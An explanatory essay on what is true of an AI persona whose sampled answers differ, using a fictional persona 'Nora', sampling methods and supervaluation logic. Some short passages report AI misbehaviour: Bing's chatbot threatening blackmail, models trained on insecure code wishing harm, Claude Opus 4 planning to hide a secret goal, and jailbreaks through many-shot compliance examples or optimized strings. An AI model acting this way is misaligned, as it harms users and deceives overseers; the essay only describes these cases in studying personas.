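# What is true of an AI persona when its sampled answers differ

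## What a persona is and why some of its traits are unsettled

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to each fragment that might come next. A program uses these probabilities to write a reply one fragment at a time. When the passage describes a character and then asks that character a question, the reply is usually in the character's voice. Such a character is a persona. Examples include the helpful assistant in a commercial chatbot and a grumpy lighthouse keeper invented by a user.

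Descriptions of personas tend to be short. A description of a lighthouse keeper might cover his temper and his job but leave out his shoe size. If a user asks him for it, he will probably give a number, and if the model generates the reply again, he may give a different one. Both replies come from the same model and the same description, and neither looks like a mistake, so it is unclear what, if anything, is true about his shoe size. Philosophers have argued for decades about similar gaps in novels and plays, though readers can't question those characters.

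### From a context to a reply

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The context is all the text that the model conditions on when it produces a reply. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) defines this kind of model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the context and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. Sometimes one token gets nearly all the probability. In an example from *Can Large Language Models Think?* (Chalmers, 2023), "dog" gets more than 99% after "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The probability would probably be spread much more widely after "My favourite colour is".

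The program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a marker for the end of the reply. Each reply produced this way is a sample. Apart from tiny hardware effects, the network gives the same probabilities every time for a given context, so chance enters only at the draws. Two samples differ because their draws came out differently, and once one token differs, everything after it follows from a different context.

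The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If "green" has probability 0.2 and a full stop after "green" has probability 0.5, the reply "green." has probability 0.1. Any particular long reply is therefore very improbable. This hardly matters for questions about a character, because many wordings give the same answer. For example, "I had a brother" and "There was my brother, God help me" both mean that the character had a brother. Here, the "weight" of an answer means the total probability of all the wordings that give it.

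Operators can also adjust how random the draws are, with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the program squares them, giving 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 0.69 and 0.31. At T = 2 they move closer together, to about 0.55 and 0.45. As T falls towards zero, the most probable token's probability approaches 1. In the limiting case, called greedy decoding, the program picks the most probable token at every step. A low temperature can therefore make a persona give the same shoe size almost every time, even if its description doesn't specify one.

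### Where the character comes from

A model that only continues text does not yet have a particular persona. Shanahan and colleagues describe two steps that turn it into a conversational partner. Developers embed the model in a turn-taking system that alternates the user's text with the model's continuations, and they place a dialogue prompt at the start of the context, which the user usually doesn't see. The prompt has a preamble that sets the scene and briefly describes the character, followed by sample dialogue in script format. The most plausible continuation of this text is what someone who fits the description would say next.

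Training contributes as well. The novels, screenplays, biographies and interview transcripts in the training data supply a huge stock of characters to draw on. Developers then usually train the model further, for example on human ratings of its replies, and as Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, note, this can leave it with a default character that appears even when no prompt asks for one. (An account called the persona selection model treats this further training as the selection and refinement of one character from the stock.)

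The conversation also shapes the persona, because each exchange joins the context and can extend or override what the prompt set out. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was meant to be a search assistant but in February 2023 threatened users with blackmail and declared its love for them. Rejected lovers are a familiar trope, so once a conversation starts to read like a love triangle, the model is more likely to continue it as one.

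A persona is the character that training, instructions and dialogue have specified so far. It can have little detail at the start of a conversation and much more an hour later.

### Lestrade's blood type

The classic puzzle about characters with few specified traits comes from fiction. In *Truth in fiction* (1978), the philosopher David Lewis asked for the blood type of Inspector Lestrade, from the Sherlock Holmes stories, and whether Holmes had an odd or an even number of hairs on his head when he first met Watson. Lewis thought it absurd to suppose that these questions have answers. He analyzed truth in fiction by considering possible worlds where someone tells the story as known fact.

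A trait isn't unsettled just because the text doesn't mention it. Conan Doyle never mentions Holmes's liver, yet Holmes plainly has one; according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019), the stories leave indeterminate whether it is of average size. Readers fill in a great deal from background knowledge and from what the author evidently took for granted. Under Blumberg and Holguín's working definition in *Fictional Reality* (2024), a claim is indeterminate when neither the work's explicit content, nor what the author intended or believed to be true in it, nor anything else of that sort settles it. They admit that they have no algorithm for sorting the settled claims from the rest and rely on clear examples.

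The gap is not ordinary ignorance either. Hamlet bleeds in the last act, so he has blood, but Rouille observes in *Disagreeing about fiction* that nothing in the play determines his blood group. More research into Shakespeare would not help. Most philosophers of fiction have followed Lewis in thinking that there is no unknowable true answer either. Blumberg and Holguín disagree, and hold that there is a fact about how many hairs Holmes has.

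When a fiction leaves a gap like this, an "either-or" statement can be true in it even though neither half is, and the same goes for personas. *Truth in Fiction via Non-Standard Belief Revision* (Badura, 2016) uses the example of Frodo, the hobbit in *The Lord of the Rings*. It is not true in the story that Frodo is left-handed, or that he is right-handed, but it does seem true that he is one or the other. Badura adds that this does not mean Frodo breaks the laws of logic, since the story just doesn't specify which hand he prefers.

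A persona has the same kind of gaps. A trait is *open* if neither the context nor anything the context plainly implies settles it. The context implies that the lighthouse keeper has feet, for example, but his shoe size is open.

But readers can't ask Lestrade a question and get a reply, and Conan Doyle has stopped writing. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* draws the contrast in causal terms: a reader moved by Frodo's story is affected by what Tolkien wrote, not by Frodo, whereas a language model responds to the user's own words. Writers do sometimes return to fill a gap. Blumberg and Holguín discuss the television series *JAG*, which ended with a tossed coin still in the air; years later a magazine announced that another series would reveal how it had landed. With a persona, anyone can fill a gap in seconds by typing a question. But they can also go back to the same point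 in the conversation and ask again, and the answers may disagree, so one answer may not settle the question.

### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues explain the situation with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose a person guesses and a chatbot is told to think of an object without naming it. A human in the chatbot's role would pick an object, perhaps a teapot, and stick to it, but in their account the chatbot never picks one. It generates each answer on the spot, consistently with its earlier answers, and each answer rules out some of the remaining objects.

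The guesser then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its earlier answers. When the guesser regenerates the reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits them just as well. According to the paper, this could not happen if the chatbot had chosen an object at the start.

"Role Play with Large Language Models" compares a chatbot's language model to an improvising actor rather than one who has studied a scripted part in advance. The model doesn't commit to a single, fully specified character. At each point, a range of characters fits the conversation so far, some more probable than others. The paper calls this range a *superposition of simulacra* (simulated characters) and credits the idea to a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. Much of the current talk of characters "in superposition" goes back to these two texts. The word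 comes from quantum mechanics, but here it just means a probability distribution over characters, which narrows as each token is drawn.

The regenerated answer in the game is good evidence that the *text* has not fixed an object, which is enough for the point about open traits. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside the network, because a model might strongly favour "teapot" from the first move and still occasionally produce "kettle" when an answer is sampled. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model represents its possible characters internally. Researchers have since run experiments on whether models settle on this kind of hidden answer before revealing it.

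The paper also mentions that a chatbot could easily change this result by writing the object down in a monologue that the user never sees. Many current models write hidden reasoning before they reply. As long as a note reading "teapot" stays in the context, every honest regeneration should say teapot, and the trait is no longer open, even though the guesser can't tell. If the regeneration deletes the note and samples a new one, the object can change again. Whether a trait is open therefore depends on the whole context, including parts the user can't see.

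### What has the traits?

Saying that a persona has an open trait assumes that something has the trait, and philosophers disagree about what that something is. Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people who chat with a language model are talking to a virtual entity bound to a conversation thread, and that this entity has at least quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He thinks the abstract model is a poor candidate, and so is the hardware, since a single conversation may run on many machines. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends a similar candidate, the virtual instance, meaning one model as it runs on one conversation. If a service switches models partway through a conversation, Chalmers's thread continues, but a new virtual instance replaces the old one. Keeling and Street argue that characters emerge in the exchange between user and model and are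 plausibly real, because attributing beliefs and desires to them predicts the conversation better than any description of the machinery does. They also deny that such characters are a special case of fictional characters. *Fictionalism about Personas*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues instead that personas are fictional characters that the model generates, and that interpretability researchers should distinguish the model's properties from those of its characters.

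The puzzle changes with the choice of bearer. If a persona is a fictional character, its shoe size is like Lestrade's blood type, and the old debate applies almost unchanged. If the bearer is a thread, regenerating a reply splits the thread in two, each branch has its own lighthouse keeper with his own shoe size, and the puzzle concerns what was true before the split. On Keeling and Street's view, the reason to attribute a trait is presumably that it helps predict what comes next, which an open trait does rather badly. If the bearer is the model, it has no feet, only a tendency to produce certain numbers when someone asks about them. All of these views can accept that there is a context and a probability distribution over the replies to it. The readings compared below need little more than that, so "persona" will be neutral between these views.

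### Nora

Suppose a prompt describes a persona named Nora, a retired ship's engineer with a dry manner, and includes the detail that as a child she shared her room with a brother, an accordion, or both. Suppose also that whoever wrote the prompt had no view about which, and that no hidden note settles it.

A user asks Nora who or what was in her childhood room with her. Each sample fills in the missing detail in some way, called a *completion*, and the prompt allows three. The numbers below are invented for this example and don't come from a real model. The temperature stays fixed throughout. "Had" means "had in her childhood room", so a brother down the corridor doesn't count.

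| Completion | Weight | "Nora had a brother" | "Nora had an accordion" | "Nora had both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both | 0.30 | true | true | true |
| B: brother only | 0.36 | true | false | false |
| C: accordion only | 0.34 | false | true | false |
| **Weight of the statement** | | **0.66** | **0.64** | **0.30** |

The bottom row adds up the weights of the completions in which each statement is true. "Nora had an accordion" is true in A and C, so its weight is 0.30 + 0.34 = 0.64. In a hundred regenerated replies, 64 would include the accordion, give or take about five. As in the example of Frodo's handedness, "Nora had a brother or an accordion" has weight 1 although neither half does, because it is true in all three completions.

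The table describes Nora before she answers. Suppose her first reply mentions the accordion and doesn't say whether she had a brother. That reply is now part of the context, which rules out B. If her later replies keep to the same proportions, the weight of "Nora had a brother" drops from 0.66 to 0.30/0.64, or about 0.47. The accordion is now settled in this conversation, but in another one started from the same prompt, Nora may have had a brother but no accordion.

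So did Nora have an accordion, before anybody asked?

On one reading, a statement is true of a persona if it holds in every admissible completion, false if it fails in every one, and indeterminate otherwise. A completion is admissible if it counts as a legitimate way to fill in this persona, and not as an error, a refusal or a different character. All three completions here are admissible. "Nora had an accordion" holds in A and C but fails in B, so it is indeterminate. It would still be indeterminate if B's weight shrank to 0.01, provided B remained admissible.

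On another reading, what is true of a persona is whatever the model gives the most probability. One version uses a threshold rule, which counts a statement as true if its probability reaches some fixed level below 1. Under this rule, "Nora had an accordion" is true at any threshold up to 0.64. Another version picks the single most probable completion, which in the same table is B, and so concludes that there was no accordion.

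On the remaining reading, it is already settled whether Nora had an accordion, even if the question never comes up, because there is a hidden fact about her or because she has a standing disposition to answer one way. We can't tell from the table whether she had one. The 0.64 might be evidence about the answer, or it might be the disposition itself, in which case the only thing settled about Nora is that she has a 64% chance of saying there was an accordion.

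## Which continuations count as completions of the persona

Nora's table presents her three completions as given. A model only returns text, so someone has to build the table from that text and decide which replies to leave out. These decisions matter a great deal for the first reading, because one extra completion can make a statement indeterminate.

### From a thousand replies to three completions

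Suppose some researchers ask Nora 1,000 times who or what was in her childhood room, starting from the same context each time. They note what each reply states or implies about the room, then merge the replies that differ only in wording. They end up with six piles. (The counts and quotations are fictional, like the weights.)

| Pile | Replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A: both | 288 | "My brother, and an accordion. I'd have traded either for a door." |
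| B: brother only | 346 | "Just my brother. He snored." |
| C: accordion only | 326 | "Only an accordion. Better company than most." |
| Contradicts the prompt | 15 | "Nobody and nothing. I had the place to myself." |
| Leaves the role | 15 | "As an AI, I never had a childhood." |
| Doesn't answer | 10 | "Mind your own business." |

If they discard the last 40 replies, 960 remain, and A, B and C make up 0.30, 0.36 and 0.34 of them, which are the weights in Nora's table.

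Now suppose they keep the 15 contradictions. "Nora had a brother or an accordion" then holds in 960 of 975 replies, or 98.5%, but the first reading allows no exceptions. A statement is *supertrue* if it holds in every admissible completion and *superfalse* if it fails in all of them. "Brother or accordion" is therefore no longer supertrue, even though the prompt includes it almost word for word.

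Classification errors can cause the same problem. If the researchers use another language model to sort the replies, and it misclassifies one in 200, they should expect about five errors among the 960 good replies. A single false "neither" would be enough to break an otherwise universal pattern, so any reply that does this is worth rereading by hand. A sample can also miss rare completions. One with a weight of 0.001 has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 replies, so a sample can refute the claim that something is supertrue but can't quite establish it.

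### Why there has to be a filter

The network computes a score *u* for each token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities: each token gets exp(*u*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token gets some probability, and so does every finite string of tokens. That includes replies in which Nora is a dentist, or a lighthouse, or recites a tax form. Without a filter, almost any statement about her fails in some possible continuation, and almost nothing is supertrue. (Rounding in the hardware can turn the smallest probabilities into zeros, but that is hardly a fact about Nora.)

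Training encourages models to spread their probability like this. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) explains that the penalty for a word that actually came next is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. This penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so it is safer to give every word a little probability. The paper treats the model's distribution as a mixture, λP* + (1 − λ)Q, where P* is the true distribution of text, Q is close to uniform, and λ is near 1. If λ is 0.8 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, Q adds about four in a million to each token's probability. Under this assumption, a token with a probability well above that level must have some probability in P* too.

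Even at four in a million each, unlikely tokens add up because there are so many of them. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together took up too much of GPT-2's distribution. When they sampled from all of it, a news story about unicorns in the Andes drifted to "Bolivian Cavalleros" and somebody's lunch. GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, but a newer model's softmax also gives every token a nonzero probability.

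Even recovering P* perfectly would not be enough to identify which continuations count as completions of the Nora persona. P* covers what people write, and people contradict themselves, make jokes and change the subject, so removing the noise still leaves plenty of text that isn't a legitimate completion.

### Letting the sampler decide

Most software can already filter tokens before each draw, discarding the unlikely ones and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Min-p sampling, as defined in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026), keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. One possible rule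 is that a completion is admissible if the sampler can produce it at its current settings.

In Nora's case, if we set top-p to 0.65 and treat each completion as a single token, the sampler keeps B and C and discards A. B alone has only 0.36, but B and C together have 0.70. "Nora did not have both" holds in B and in C, so it becomes supertrue, even though the prompt explicitly allows both and 288 replies gave both. Raising *p* to 0.71 restores A and makes the statement indeterminate again.

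Real samplers make the cut at every token, so the order of the sentence matters too. Suppose Nora always deals with her brother first. The probability of a brother is 0.66, which is above the 0.65 threshold, so the sampler discards every reply that begins without one, including C. Among the replies with a brother, 0.30/0.66 or about 45% add the accordion and 55% don't. Neither share reaches 0.65, so A and B both remain possible. But if she starts with the accordion, its probability of 0.64 is below the threshold, and the sampler discards nothing there or later.

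| How the reply is built | Completions left | Newly supertrue |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer in one token | B, C | "Nora did not have both" |
| Brother first, then accordion | A, B | "Nora had a brother" |
| Accordion first, then brother | A, B, C | nothing |

The weights and the setting are the same in all three rows. Nora's childhood shouldn't depend on which half of it she mentions first.

Which continuations count would also depend on the software. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) points out that the results of top-p and min-p depend on whether a program applies the temperature before or after the cut, and that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, makes the cut first by default. In the one-token case, at a temperature of 0.5 and *p* = 0.72, a program that applies the temperature first discards A because B and C then hold 0.73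 of the probability, while a program that cuts first keeps A.

These cuts remove a good deal of ordinary human writing. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the actual next token in human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles fell outside the set that a sampler would allow. Averaged over five open models, top-k with *k* = 10 excluded about 18% of the tokens, and top-p at 0.9 excluded about 8%. In a separate analysis, the exclusions fell disproportionately on content words, which are the most likely to carry a trait. These figures probably overstate the loss for personas, since a sampler that can't produce one wording of "I had an accordion" may well produce another. Still, a sampler's inability to produce a continuation is poor evidence that a human author couldn't have meant it.

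### A probability floor

Hewitt and colleagues object to top-p in particular because it can discard a fairly probable token just because more probable ones already add up to *p*. When a document opens with "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p with *p* at 0.95 discards every other continuation. They prefer to discard tokens whose probability is below a low threshold, which is either fixed or drops further when the distribution is spread out.

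Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold, or floor, can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability. Measurements also favour floors. In all five models that Garcés Arias and colleagues tested, some floor settings excluded fewer human tokens than top-p at 0.9 while keeping a smaller set of tokens on average, though even the best floor excluded 4–5% of human tokens.

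A floor is a decent way to remove noise, but it doesn't reliably pick out the admissible completions. For Nora, a floor of 0.02 on the merged piles would give exactly the right table only because each bad pile happens to have a share of 0.015 or less. Suppose the weight of B shrinks to 0.01. The contradictions are now more common than B, so any floor that removes them also removes B, and "Nora had an accordion" becomes supertrue. Yet a brother without an accordion would still suit Nora even if he rarely appeared in the samples, and the contradictions would be no more legitimate if there were 300 of them.

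### Consistency, character and the designer's wishes

Another kind of test is based on what the replies mean, and the obvious one is consistency with the context. It removes the 15 contradictions for the right reason, but on its own it lets in too much. A page of computer code would pass, because it contradicts nothing in Nora's prompt. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a real case at Anthropic in which a user message containing only the word "prompt" in curly brackets led Claude Opus 4.5 to continue a Python script. They think the model had stopped simulating its usual character, which they call the Assistant, and was just continuing what looked like a code file.

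A reply also has to be in character, which excludes code and replies that begin "As an AI". This test takes judgement, and it's easy to apply too strictly. A reply passes if it still presents this character's life, even if its manner is wrong for the character. For example, if Nora gushes about her brother for three paragraphs, the gushing is out of character, but her having a brother still fits.

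Another test is whether the designer would approve of the continuation. For Nora this adds nothing, because whoever wrote the prompt had no view. If the writer had secretly pictured a brother and no accordion, only B would pass, even though no reader could find that in the text. Novelists sometimes announce such views. *Elusive Fictional Truth* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne, 2022) discusses the 2016 play that cast Noma Dumezweni, a Black actor, as Hermione from the Harry Potter books. After the casting, J.K. Rowling remarked that the books never specified white skin. The paper argues that remarks like this bring up a possibility many readers had ignored, rather than reveal a truth that was in the books all along.

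The designer of a commercial assistant has a better claim to decide which continuations count, because developers can train the character to fit their wishes. Marks and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's published constitution for Claude helps constitute the character. But training can miss its target. In experiments they review, models trained to write insecure code went on to express a desire to harm people. Presumably no designer would approve of those replies, but they still belong to the persona that the training produced, even though it isn't the persona the designer wanted.

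The most defensible filter is probably to count only continuations that are consistent and in character. A low cutoff can be used to remove gibberish so that people don't have to read it, but it shouldn't affect any conclusions about Nora.

### Refusals, jokes and lies

"Mind your own business" passes both tests, but it fits A, B and C equally well, so leaving it out doesn't affect what is supertrue. Leaving it out can affect the weights, because we then assume that the Noras who refused would have split like the rest. With ten refusals this makes little difference, since the share of accordions lies between 63.3% and 64.3%, but with 600 it could make a very large difference. "I can't remember" is different because it fills in another open trait, her memory.

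Jokes are hard to classify because the prompt gives Nora a dry manner. Her answer "Something loud, full of wind and impossible to shut" could describe a brother or an accordion. The researchers can group it with the refusals, or continue that conversation and ask what she meant.

When Nora might be lying, researchers have to separate what she says from what is true. Suppose a reply has her deny owning an accordion while, in a narrated aside, she pushes the case under the bed with her foot. That reply implies that she has one. Without such a clue, researchers have no basis for calling anything a lie and have to take her word for it. Hidden reasoning sometimes supplies the clue. In one test, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal. The model went on to describe the goal as making paperclips and planned to keep quiet about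 it. The part of the visible answer they print contains nothing about paperclips. Anyone reading only the answer would have recorded the wrong completion.

They also discuss a character in a story who states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have meant the character to be wrong, may not have known better, or may have used the number for something else, such as a coded message. The same explanations could apply to the 15 contradictions in Nora's sample. If "I had the place to myself" is Nora's lie or bad memory, the reply is admissible, and it is still true that she had a brother or an accordion. If the model lost track of the prompt, the reply is an error. Without a sign of deceit, error seems the better guess, because Nora has no apparent reason to lie. "Brother or accordion" is supertrue either way.

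### One Nora or two

Marks and colleagues imagine a model that has learned two characters. Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob only up to 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob for questions about the Olympics, in which case neither character is lying. Both versions produce the same "I don't know". If researchers pooled Bob's replies with Alice's, it would look indeterminate whether Alice knows anything about the 2024 Olympics, even though she does.

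Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, counts a vague sentence as true if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise. The first reading takes its basic idea from this. Fine compares an ambiguous sentence to several pictures laid on top of each other, and a vague one to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin for completing it. All the ways of finishing the picture start from the same basis and follow the same notes. Nora is like the unfinished picture, because A, B and C all keep the engineer, the dry manner and the condition on the room, and differ only where the prompt left something unspecified. Alice and Bob are like two separate pictures, because the model had already learned what each of them knows.

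The formal statement in *the persona selection model* seems to imply a different way of counting personas. On that account, training leaves a distribution over Assistant personas, and context and chance affect which one appears in a given conversation, so a Nora with a brother and a Nora without one could be two personas. This is mostly a difference in terminology, because one can group all the characters in the distribution that share everything the context has settled, call the group one persona, and call its members completions.

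Deciding which continuations count is harder when the input changes the character's behaviour. Some prompts contain a long series of examples in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests, and it then complies with the next one. According to Marks and colleagues, these examples give the model overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. Other attacks use near-gibberish strings found by an optimization program. Marks and colleagues doubt that the model treats these strings as evidence about anyone's character, and compare using them to getting the author of a story drunk. If they are right, compliance in the first case is part of the persona that the conversation has established, while compliance in the second is an error. The two replies could be identical, so a filter may sometimes need information about how a reply was produced.

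Rewording the question causes a milder problem. The question is part of the context, so "Who was in your room?" and "Did you have an accordion?" may give different weights (a later section covers how different). If neither wording changes anything the prompt settles about Nora, it seems reasonable to treat both as questions to the same Nora and accept any legitimate completion that either produces. Combining the weights would also require deciding how much each wording should count.

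Translation can change which details an answer leaves open. Japanese has separate everyday words for an older and a younger brother, so a Nora who answers in Japanese will often specify which she has, while the English Nora leaves it open. The Japanese answer still counts as a completion, and the researchers can ignore the extra detail when they merge replies.

### Fine's conditions

Fine officially leaves admissibility undefined, as a primitive notion, but he puts conditions on it. The main one comes from cases like a blob on the border between pink and red. Neither "the blob is pink" nor "the blob is red" is true, yet "it is pink and red" is false and "it is pink or red" is true. Fine calls truths of this kind penumbral, and every admissible sharpening has to respect them. "Nora had a brother or an accordion" is the corresponding truth here, and the 15 contradictions fail this condition.

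His stability condition requires that making things more precise never overturn what is already settled. The replies that leave the role fail this condition, since an AI that never had a childhood is not a retired ship's engineer. His resolution condition requires that anything unsettled can be settled either way. The top-p cut at 0.65 fails this condition relative to what Nora's prompt leaves open, because "both" can then be settled only one way.

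Another of Fine's conditions, completeability, fits personas less well. It requires that every partial sharpening extend to a complete one, which leaves nothing open, but every reply leaves something open. Completion A omits the brother's name and Nora's shoe size, so it stands for a huge number of more detailed Noras. This is harmless for questions about the room, because these Noras all agree on the answers. Fine also offers a version that needs only partial sharpenings. In that version, a sentence counts as true if every later stage of sharpening can be sharpened further to one that makes it true. This may suit a conversation better, since it can always continue.

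### Possibilities that nobody is considering

Nothing in the prompt rules out that Nora has a glass eye, or that her brother was a ghost. If every consistent possibility counts, it isn't supertrue that she has two working eyes, which seems wrong. Bourne and Caddick Bourne answer the parallel problem in fiction by distinguishing possibilities that a story eliminates from possibilities that readers properly ignore. When a character named Immanuel sits down to write a letter, the story may leave open whether he uses his left hand or his right. It also doesn't rule out that he writes with his feet, but readers normally don't consider that, so it is true by default that he writes with his hands.

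The rules for ignoring come from David Lewis's theory of knowledge. People may generally ignore what those around them ignore, but once someone raises a possibility, nobody in that conversation is ignoring it any more. Asking whether Immanuel writes with his feet is enough to make it indefinite whether he does. People can later drift back to ignoring the possibility.

This explains why Nora has two working eyes until someone asks. It also creates a difficulty for studying personas by sampling. Researchers who read a million replies will come across glass eyes and ghosts, and will then no longer be ignoring those possibilities, so closer study leaves them with fewer default truths. Bourne and Caddick Bourne find the same thing in literary interpretation, which is why they call fictional truth elusive.

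Bourne and Caddick Bourne also think that some possibilities aren't worth raising. Someone might suggest that Sherlock Holmes is a robot and, when shown passages about his body, reply that he is a partly organic robot. They judge such suggestions by what people want from the discussion. A ghost brother might be welcome in a comic role-play but a nuisance in a serious one. If so, the admissible completions of Nora depend partly on what her users are doing with her.

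### The edge of "admissible"

Some replies are still borderline. Suppose a reply gives Nora a concertina and no brother. If a concertina is a kind of accordion, the reply belongs to C. If it isn't, the reply contradicts the prompt and the researchers should discard it. Either way, "brother or accordion" is supertrue, because the reply belongs to C only if it makes that statement true.

In other cases, a borderline continuation does affect what is true of the persona. Suppose that in a second batch of replies, one puts Nora's childhood room on a canal barge, one on a submarine and one on a moon base. The barge reply counts as a completion of Nora, and the moon base reply surely describes a different character. The submarine reply is borderline, so it's unclear whether "Nora grew up above water" is supertrue or indeterminate, and more sampling won't settle it.

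Fine calls this higher-order vagueness. He repeats the original move one level up, counting a statement as definitely true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line around "admissible". But "acceptable" may also be vague, and he sees no natural place to stop, although he admits that we lack intuitions beyond the second or third level. A statement can therefore be definitely true without being definitely definitely true.

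It is usually enough for the researchers to run two filters, a strict one that excludes the submarine and a lenient one that includes it. Anything supertrue under the lenient filter is also supertrue under the strict one, because a claim that holds in every completion still holds when some are removed. The lenient filter is therefore the safer basis for saying what is true of Nora, though it supports fewer claims.

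### Does the filter assume the answer?

A critic could object that the procedure is circular. The researchers discarded "I had the place to myself" because Nora had a brother or an accordion, and then concluded the same thing about her from the continuations that remained.

The critic is right about that statement. Fine also builds penumbral truths in at the start. The procedure adds something only for statements the filter doesn't cover, such as "Nora had an accordion". No rule in the filter favours the accordion or its absence, and replies of both kinds passed, so the verdict of "indeterminate" wasn't built in. A simple safeguard is to write the rules down before sampling and check that none of them depends on the trait being tested.

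The objection also applies when the replies agree. Suppose all 634 replies that give Nora a brother make him older than her. A younger brother would suit her just as well, and the softmax gives him some probability, so he is an admissible completion that hasn't come up yet. If consistency and character are the only tests, "if Nora had a brother, he was older" stays indeterminate however many replies agree. A probability floor could make it supertrue, but then whether it is supertrue would depend on where someone set the floor. It seems that the first reading can avoid arbitrary numbers only if its supertruths are limited to what the context implies or lets people take for granted. Sampling is then mainly useful for finding possibilities that the researchers hadn't thought of.

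This filter depends heavily on what we decide the context implies. Suppose the prompt also mentioned that Nora has always hated music. Some readers would conclude that there was no accordion, at least not one she chose, and would discard A and C as out of character. Others would think the accordion in her bedroom explained the hatred well. Each group would end up with the answer it started with, so the filter would give neither a reason to reconsider.

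## Truth in every admissible completion

Once we have settled which completions are admissible, we can apply the first reading by checking whether a statement holds in all of them, in none or in only some. For Nora this gives:

| Statement | A: both | B: brother only | C: accordion only | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora had an accordion | true | false | true | indeterminate |
| Nora had both | true | false | false | indeterminate |
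| Nora had a brother or an accordion | true | true | true | supertrue |
| If Nora had no brother, she had an accordion | true | true | true | supertrue |
| Nora had an accordion or she didn't | true | true | true | supertrue |
| Nora had neither | false | false | false | superfalse |

This method, which logicians call supervaluation, doesn't use the weights. Logicians developed it for other kinds of gap, and most of what they learned about its drawbacks also applies to Nora.

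### Pegasus's hind leg

Van Fraassen (1966), in *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic*, wanted a logic that could handle statements like "Pegasus has a white hind leg". Pegasus doesn't exist, and van Fraassen found no plausible reason to call the statement true or false. Some logicians dealt with such cases by adding truth values. Others suggested picking "true" or "false" arbitrarily, so that standard logic would still apply. Van Fraassen took up the second suggestion but made the arbitrary choice in every possible way.

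A *classical valuation*, in his terms, marks every statement true or false. The facts decide the mark for a simple statement unless one of its names refers to nothing, in which case either mark is allowed. The marks for complex statements then follow by the usual rules. Some valuations therefore mark "Pegasus has a white hind leg" true and others mark it false. The *supervaluation* keeps only the marks that are the same in every classical valuation and leaves a gap everywhere else. That statement and its negation both get gaps, but "Pegasus has a white hind leg or he doesn't" is true, because every classical valuation makes one half of it true.

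The same reasoning applies to every law of classical logic. Each law is true on every classical valuation, so it is also true on the supervaluation. A language can therefore have truth-value gaps and still keep all the classical laws.

### Connections between open traits

Fine argued that the more obvious approach, adding "indeterminate" as a third truth value to the tables for "or" and "and", cannot work. "Nora had a brother" and "Nora had an accordion" are both indeterminate, but "Nora had a brother or an accordion" is supertrue. "Nora had a brother or Nora had a brother" is indeterminate, because it means only that she had a brother. Both statements join two indeterminate halves with "or", so a table would have to give them the same value. "And" has the same problem. "Nora had a brother and an accordion" is indeterminate, while "Nora had a brother and had no brother" is superfalse.

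The tables fail because they depend only on the status of each half and not on how the halves are related. Fine's penumbral truths are about these relations. Suppose Nora's prompt added that any brother of hers was two years older. Both birth years would be open, but the difference between them would be settled. If a completion had her born in 1948, he would have to be born in 1946. A character sheet that listed each trait separately, with "unknown" beside both years, would omit the two-year difference, and software that filled in the blanks one at a time could easily make him the younger one.

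### Stories told as known fact

In his account of fiction, Lewis also checks whether a statement holds across many cases. He treats "in such-and-such fiction" as a phrase that can go in front of any statement. The resulting sentence is true if the original statement holds in the possible worlds where someone tells the story as known fact and everything else is as close as possible to our own world.

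García-Carpintero points out in *Truth in Fiction Reprised* that if we counted every world where someone tells the Holmes stories as fact, little would be true in them beyond what is explicit. It wouldn't even be true that Holmes has two nostrils. If we count only the worlds closest to ours, he does have two nostrils, but Lestrade's blood type is still open, since he is type O in some of those worlds and not in others. Closeness limits which worlds count for a story, as admissibility limits which completions count for a persona.

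Closeness to our world doesn't settle whether Nora shares her room with an accordion. Few children do, but a world isn't far from ours just because something slightly unusual happens in it. Our world already has plenty of accordions, so adding one more changes very little.

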